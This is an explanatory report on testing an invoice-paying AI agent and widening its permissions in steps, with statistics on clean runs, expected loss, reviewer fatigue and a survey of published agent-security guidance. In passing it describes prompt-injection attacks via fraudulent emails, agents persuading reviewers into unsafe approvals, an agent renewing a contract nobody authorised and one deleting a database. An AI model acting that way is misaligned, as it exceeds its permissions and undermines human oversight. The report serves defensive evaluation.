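Small tests support very little. The company's payment tests repeat each condition ten times. Even if all ten runs with a lost reply are clean, the bound is 26%, so the agent might still pay twice after one lost reply in four. (This figure comes from the exact equation, because 3/n is too rough for so few runs.)

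The bound also holds only if the company runs the test once. In practice, developers change the prompt after a failure and try again. If ten versions of the agent all have a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets through 300 runs without a failure. The company should therefore withhold some test cases from the developers and use them only for the final test.

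### Runs that resemble one another

Test runs are rarely independent, because testers make many of them from a few templates by changing names and amounts. An agent that handles one version of a template correctly will probably handle the others too, so each extra run adds less information. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent runs the test is worth:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

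Here m is the number of runs per template, and r is the correlation between runs of the same template. r is 0 if the template makes no difference to the result and 1 if all runs of a template end the same way. With 300 runs from 12 templates, m is 25. If r is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 37 independent runs.

| Runs, all clean | Templates | Effective runs (r = 0.3) | Upper bound |
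|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 100 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 12 | 37 | 8.2% |
| 1,200 | 12 | 39 | 7.7% |

The last row shows that repeating the same templates four times as often hardly helps. With this correlation, 12 templates never give more information than 12/0.3 = 40 independent runs, however many times the company repeats them. Writing new templates is more work but lowers the bound much faster.

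The company cannot estimate r from a test with no failures, because it cannot see whether failures cluster. It can estimate r from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or calculate the bound for several values of r. For 300 runs from 12 templates, the bound is about 3% if r is 0.1 and 13% if r is 0.5.

The invoice agent's 550 attacked runs come from 55 cases with ten repeats each. If r is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 149 independent runs, and a clean result gives an upper bound of 2% instead of 0.5%. Even 2% is probably too low, since cases that share a channel or an attacker's goal also resemble one another.

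### Attackers choose the case

Both bounds apply to situations drawn the same way as the test cases. Suppose the agent resists all but one in 1,000 wordings of an attack. A test of 300 randomly chosen wordings has a 74% chance of missing the one that works, in which case the company would calculate a bound of 1%. That bound is correct for a random wording, but an attacker who finds the one that works can put it in every email.

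An attacker who searches for injections that work can greatly raise the attack success rate, as the revised texts did in BrowseSafe++. The company should therefore judge attack risk from its own adaptive search. If that search finds nothing, the result applies only to attackers of similar skill who make a similar number of attempts.

### Exposure over time

A failure rate per attempt becomes more alarming once it is clear how many attempts there will be. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If a fraudster had the same chance with each email and sent the company 200 of them, about four a week for a year, the chance of at least one success would be

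1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

As in the earlier uses of this formula, the calculation assumes independent attempts, so 63% is only a rough guide.

The number of tool faults depends on the company's own traffic. At 40 payments a week, the invoice agent makes 2,080 a year. If the bank's reply gets lost once in 500 payments, the agent will face about four lost replies a year. Even if it paid twice in 26% of those cases, the upper bound from the ten clean runs, the company would expect only about one duplicate payment a year.

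### Size and reversibility of the loss

To compare such different risks, the company can estimate what each would cost in a year:

expected loss = occasions × failure rate × loss that remains after repair

The occasions and losses in this table are invented, and the failure rates come from the examples above.

| Failure | Occasions a year | Failure rate | Loss after repair | Expected loss a year |
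|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ledger entry, old value kept | 2,080 | 1% | £20 of staff time | £416 |
| Supplier paid twice after a lost reply, then refunds | 4 | 26% | £50 of staff time | £52 |
| Payment to a fraudster | 200 | 0.5% | £4,200 | £4,200 |

The lowest failure rate produces the largest loss, because nobody can get the fraudster's money back.

Expected loss doesn't show the worst case, however. A fraudster who can choose the amount won't stop at £4,200, and it's hard to put a price on an email that shows one supplier's terms to another. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends assessing an agent's maximum completed effect, the most serious outcome it can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For payments, this depends on the bank's limits and how quickly staff notice a problem, not on how often the model fails. With a daily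 limit of £6,000 and an employee who checks the statement every working morning, an attacker could take £6,000 on an ordinary day and £18,000 over a weekend.

### Permissions for the invoice agent

The company can grant permissions in four steps, and different tools can be at different steps. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends widening an agent's autonomy separately for each type of operation, based on what the agent proposed, what a person decided and what happened next. It also recommends restoring human approval if the evidence gets worse.

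| Step | Evidence needed to start | What stops it | Limit that holds if the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Clean controls completed; gaps in faulty data reported in the read-fault tests | An invented figure in a report | Credentials that cannot write, and no connection to outside addresses |
| Drafts for approval | Attack and task-tampering cases run; employees catch planted errors in drafts | An employee approves a planted error | The agent can save a draft but has no credential to release it |
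| Small reversible writes | Retry, restart and compensation tests passed; adaptive search finds no harmful write within the limits | Any duplicate or unauthorised write | The bank and ledger enforce the limits on payees, amounts and repeats |
| Wider writes | Tests that combine attacks and faults passed; several months without a stop at the previous step | The same events, or yearly losses above budget | Higher limits, still enforced by the services; a person handles new payees and changed bank details |

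The agent can start using "read mail" and "look up supplier" immediately, although reading can still do harm. OpenAI's guide points out that a disclosure often cannot be undone, so at this step the agent's answers should go only to the employee who asked.

"Update ledger" is the best candidate for the first unsupervised write because staff can restore an old entry. The ledger should keep earlier values and block any attempt to mark an invoice as paid without a reference from the bank. Otherwise, a seemingly minor ledger mistake could leave a supplier unpaid for weeks without staff noticing.

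"Create payment" needs tighter limits. At the third step, the bank might accept payments only to registered accounts, up to £2,500 each and £6,000 a day, with an idempotency key based on the invoice number. Three of the six debts in the truncated supplier list are small enough to qualify, and they total £5,210. If the bank cannot detect repeated requests, "create payment" should stay at the draft step, because a redelivered request could pay the same invoice twice.

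A limit on payees and amounts can still let through a payment that nobody authorised. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount are permitted, but the renewal commits the company to a contract. Requiring every payment to match an existing purchase order would block the renewal. The case is also worth adding to the tests because it involves no attacker or fault.

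"Send mail" should stay at the draft step longer than "update ledger" because sending is irreversible. The company could make an exception for a fixed payment notice sent to the registered address, with the harness filling in the amount and the bank's reference. An attacker who controlled the model could still trigger a notice at the wrong time, but could not choose its words or recipient. Refund requests are rare enough for a person to approve each one.

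The record of approved drafts helps the company decide when to move on, but it has the same statistical limits as the tests. At 40 payments a week, the company needs about eight weeks to collect 300 drafts. If employees approve all 300 without changes, the 1% bound holds only if they would have noticed any errors. There may also have been no attacks or lost replies in those eight weeks, in which case the record can't show how the agent handles them.

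According to OpenAI's guide, ending an agent's task may leave a valid access token with another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. The company should therefore rehearse stopping the agent in the test environment, halfway through a batch of payments, and count any payments the effect ledger records after the stop. Someone also has to check separately for payments the bank had already accepted, because these may still go through.

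### The limits of human approval

At the draft step, the company's safety depends on an employee who reads 40 drafts a week. If one draft in 200 is wrong, that employee sees an error about once every five weeks, and people who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them.

AWS's principles also warn that when every action needs approval, reviewers approve by reflex, and the liability shifts to them even though they were bound to fail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it. The agent can also make the reviewer less careful. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists the main risks of agents in its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025). According to a summary by the login-software company Auth0, one entry covers attacks that use an agent's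 persuasive, humanlike manner to manipulate people into unsafe actions.

The company can test its reviewers as it tests the agent, by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue. If the reviewers catch all of the first 20, the upper bound on their miss rate is 14%. The payment system must block these drafts even if someone approves them.

The agent's and the employee's errors may be related, so multiplying that 14% by the agent's failure rate doesn't give the chance that both fail. A convincing forged invoice may deceive both, and the employee may know only what the agent has written about it. The approval screen should therefore take the account number from the supplier register and the expected amount from the purchase order, and show both next to the draft. Asking for approval less often also helps. In the earlier example, labels cut requests from 40 a week to three.

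### What published guidance asks for

None of the guidance below is binding on an ordinary company, even where it uses the word "must". Most of it comes from companies that sell agents or tools for controlling them.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is the main exception. The September 2026 guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute is a chapter in an e-book, which Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes in detail. AWS's own summary of the chapter, *Agentic security*, also promotes three AWS security products. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* is the most specific document on testing.

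| Guidance | Condition for writing without approval | Tests it asks for | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Rule of Two | The agent lacks at least one of three risky properties, or has another reliable form of validation | None as a condition | Promotes Meta's own protection tools |
| SANS and AWS, as reported by Help Net Security | A policy allows the specific call, and its possible impact is low | 30 days of normal activity recorded before tuning alarms | AWS sells security services |
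| AWS, testing guidance | The agent passes a set of failure tests before each deployment | Failed tools, failed coordination, disrupted business processes | Recommends AWS test products |
| OpenAI | An independent check comes before sending funds or changing records | Planted instructions and inappropriate tool calls | Sells agents |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | The task is low-risk and not sensitive | Sandbox, attack and failure tests | None |

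Meta's rule is the easiest to apply because it requires no measurement. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three, so under the rule it needs supervision or another reliable form of validation. Limiting it to drafts removes the third property. The company could also have one session read the email and another make the payment, but if the first passes the email's text to the second, the second also processes untrustworthy input.

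The Rule of Two targets prompt injection, and Meta states that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted data can still make the same payment twice after a timeout, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database with no attacker involved. A company that followed only the Rule of Two would have no reason to run the fault tests.

The SANS and AWS chapter covers mistakes as well as attacks. It mainly recommends blocking every tool call by default and allowing one only if a policy engine permits it after checking what it affects. Backups should be out of reach of the agent's credentials, and a circuit breaker should suspend the agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. High-impact actions go to a person whatever the confidence score, while low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. The confidence score can't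 reveal redelivery, however, because the agent sees only a success message.

Help Net Security points out that collecting 30 days of normal activity before tuning the alarms would leave the riskiest agents running without tuned alarms for that month, because the chapter recommends starting with them. The invoice agent could spend the month at the draft step, but the alarms would need adjusting again once it started to write.

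AWS's testing guidance comes closest to making test results a condition of deployment. It calls for a mandatory stage in the release process that blocks any new version that handles failures worse than the last one. It also includes tests in which every tool works but the business process has changed. For the invoice agent, an approver might be on holiday, or a supplier might start sending invoices in a new format. The guidance gives no pass mark, and the mandatory stage is a rule that the company sets for itself.

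The six agencies are the most restrictive. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August 2026, after an incident with an agent. Taken literally, the agencies' advice would probably keep the invoice agent at the draft step permanently, because paying suppliers is hardly low-risk. Yet the joint guidance also recommends expanding access in phases and classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. A small payment to a registered supplier, with a daily limit at the bank, might qualify as low-risk, but the agencies leave that judgement to the organisation. They do insist that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

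OWASP's list catalogues risks, so it has no conditions that an agent can pass or fail. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's main principle as "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. The older principle of least privilege limits what an agent can access. An agent that has to ask before making each payment has the same privilege as one that pays on its own, but less agency.

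The United States has no finished standard that would settle these differences. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, written for CAISI, that companies and researchers widely regard agent security as a barrier to adoption and that many asked the government for guidance on implementation. The report sets no requirements. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed versions of its security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

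### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies to the system that the company tested. The joint guidance describes an invented purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents came to trust its output, and an attacker who took over a minor tool could approve payments.

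| Change | Why the old result may not hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any behaviour may change | All |
| Prompt | Resistance to attacks and care over repeats depend on the wording | Adaptive search, clean controls, retry tests |
| Tool description | The agent may use the tool differently, or the text may contain an attack | Attack cases for that tool, clean controls |
| Tool contract | A retry that was safe may now create a duplicate | Retry, restart and compensation tests |
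| Harness | Automatic retries, error messages or the handling of keys may change | Fault, retry, restart and combined tests |
| Data source | An attacker may have a new channel, or the data new gaps | Attack cases for that source, read-fault tests, clean controls |

Changes to the tool contract are easy to miss because nothing changes in the company's own software. For example, the bank might start deleting idempotency keys sooner. OpenAI's guide warns that an update may also add a write action to a connector that could only read, and recommends blocking the new action until someone has reviewed it.

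The harness can detect some of these changes by storing the approved model version and tool descriptions and comparing them at the start of every session. If anything differs, it can return the agent to the draft step. For changes the harness cannot detect, the company could repeat a small set of tests every week. If the true failure rate had risen to 5%, 50 independent runs would show at least one failure 92% of the time. If it had risen to 1%, they would do so only 39% of the time, so the weekly tests can catch a large increase but cannot replace the full test.

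Some changes need a new calculation but no new test. If the company doubles its number of suppliers, the agent may fail at the same rate, but there will be more payments that could go wrong and more senders that an attacker could impersonate.

### Fixed numerical thresholds

Some companies may want a rule such as "no more than 1% harmful writes". The main argument for such a rule is that the company sets it before anyone sees the results. Without one, a team under pressure to launch can find a reason to accept four failures in 300 runs. With a fixed limit, software can also automatically block a release that exceeds it, and testers must work out how many runs they need.

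Critics can reply that the number means little unless the test is specified too. Claude Sonnet 5 would have passed a 5% threshold against the original attacks in BrowseSafe++ and failed it badly against the adapted ones. A threshold also gives testers an incentive to choose easy cases, and developers an incentive to tune the agent to the cases they know. A single number counts a wrong ledger entry the same as a theft of £42,000. The six agencies also say that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

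A threshold makes most sense for ordinary faults, where the company can count the occasions and estimate the loss. Suppose it accepts £400 a year in staff time for correcting ledger entries. With 2,080 entries a year and £20 per correction, the highest acceptable failure rate is

400 / (2,080 × 20) ≈ 1%

The company should compare this with the upper bound, not the observed rate. It therefore needs about 300 independent clean runs before the agent may update the ledger on its own, or considerably more if the runs share templates.

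A pass mark can't serve the same purpose for attacks, because the attacker decides how many attempts to make and which cases to try. Finding a harmful write in the adaptive search is a good reason to refuse permission, but finding none is not enough to justify granting it. The company should decide how much money it can afford to lose before someone notices, and have the bank enforce a limit below that amount.
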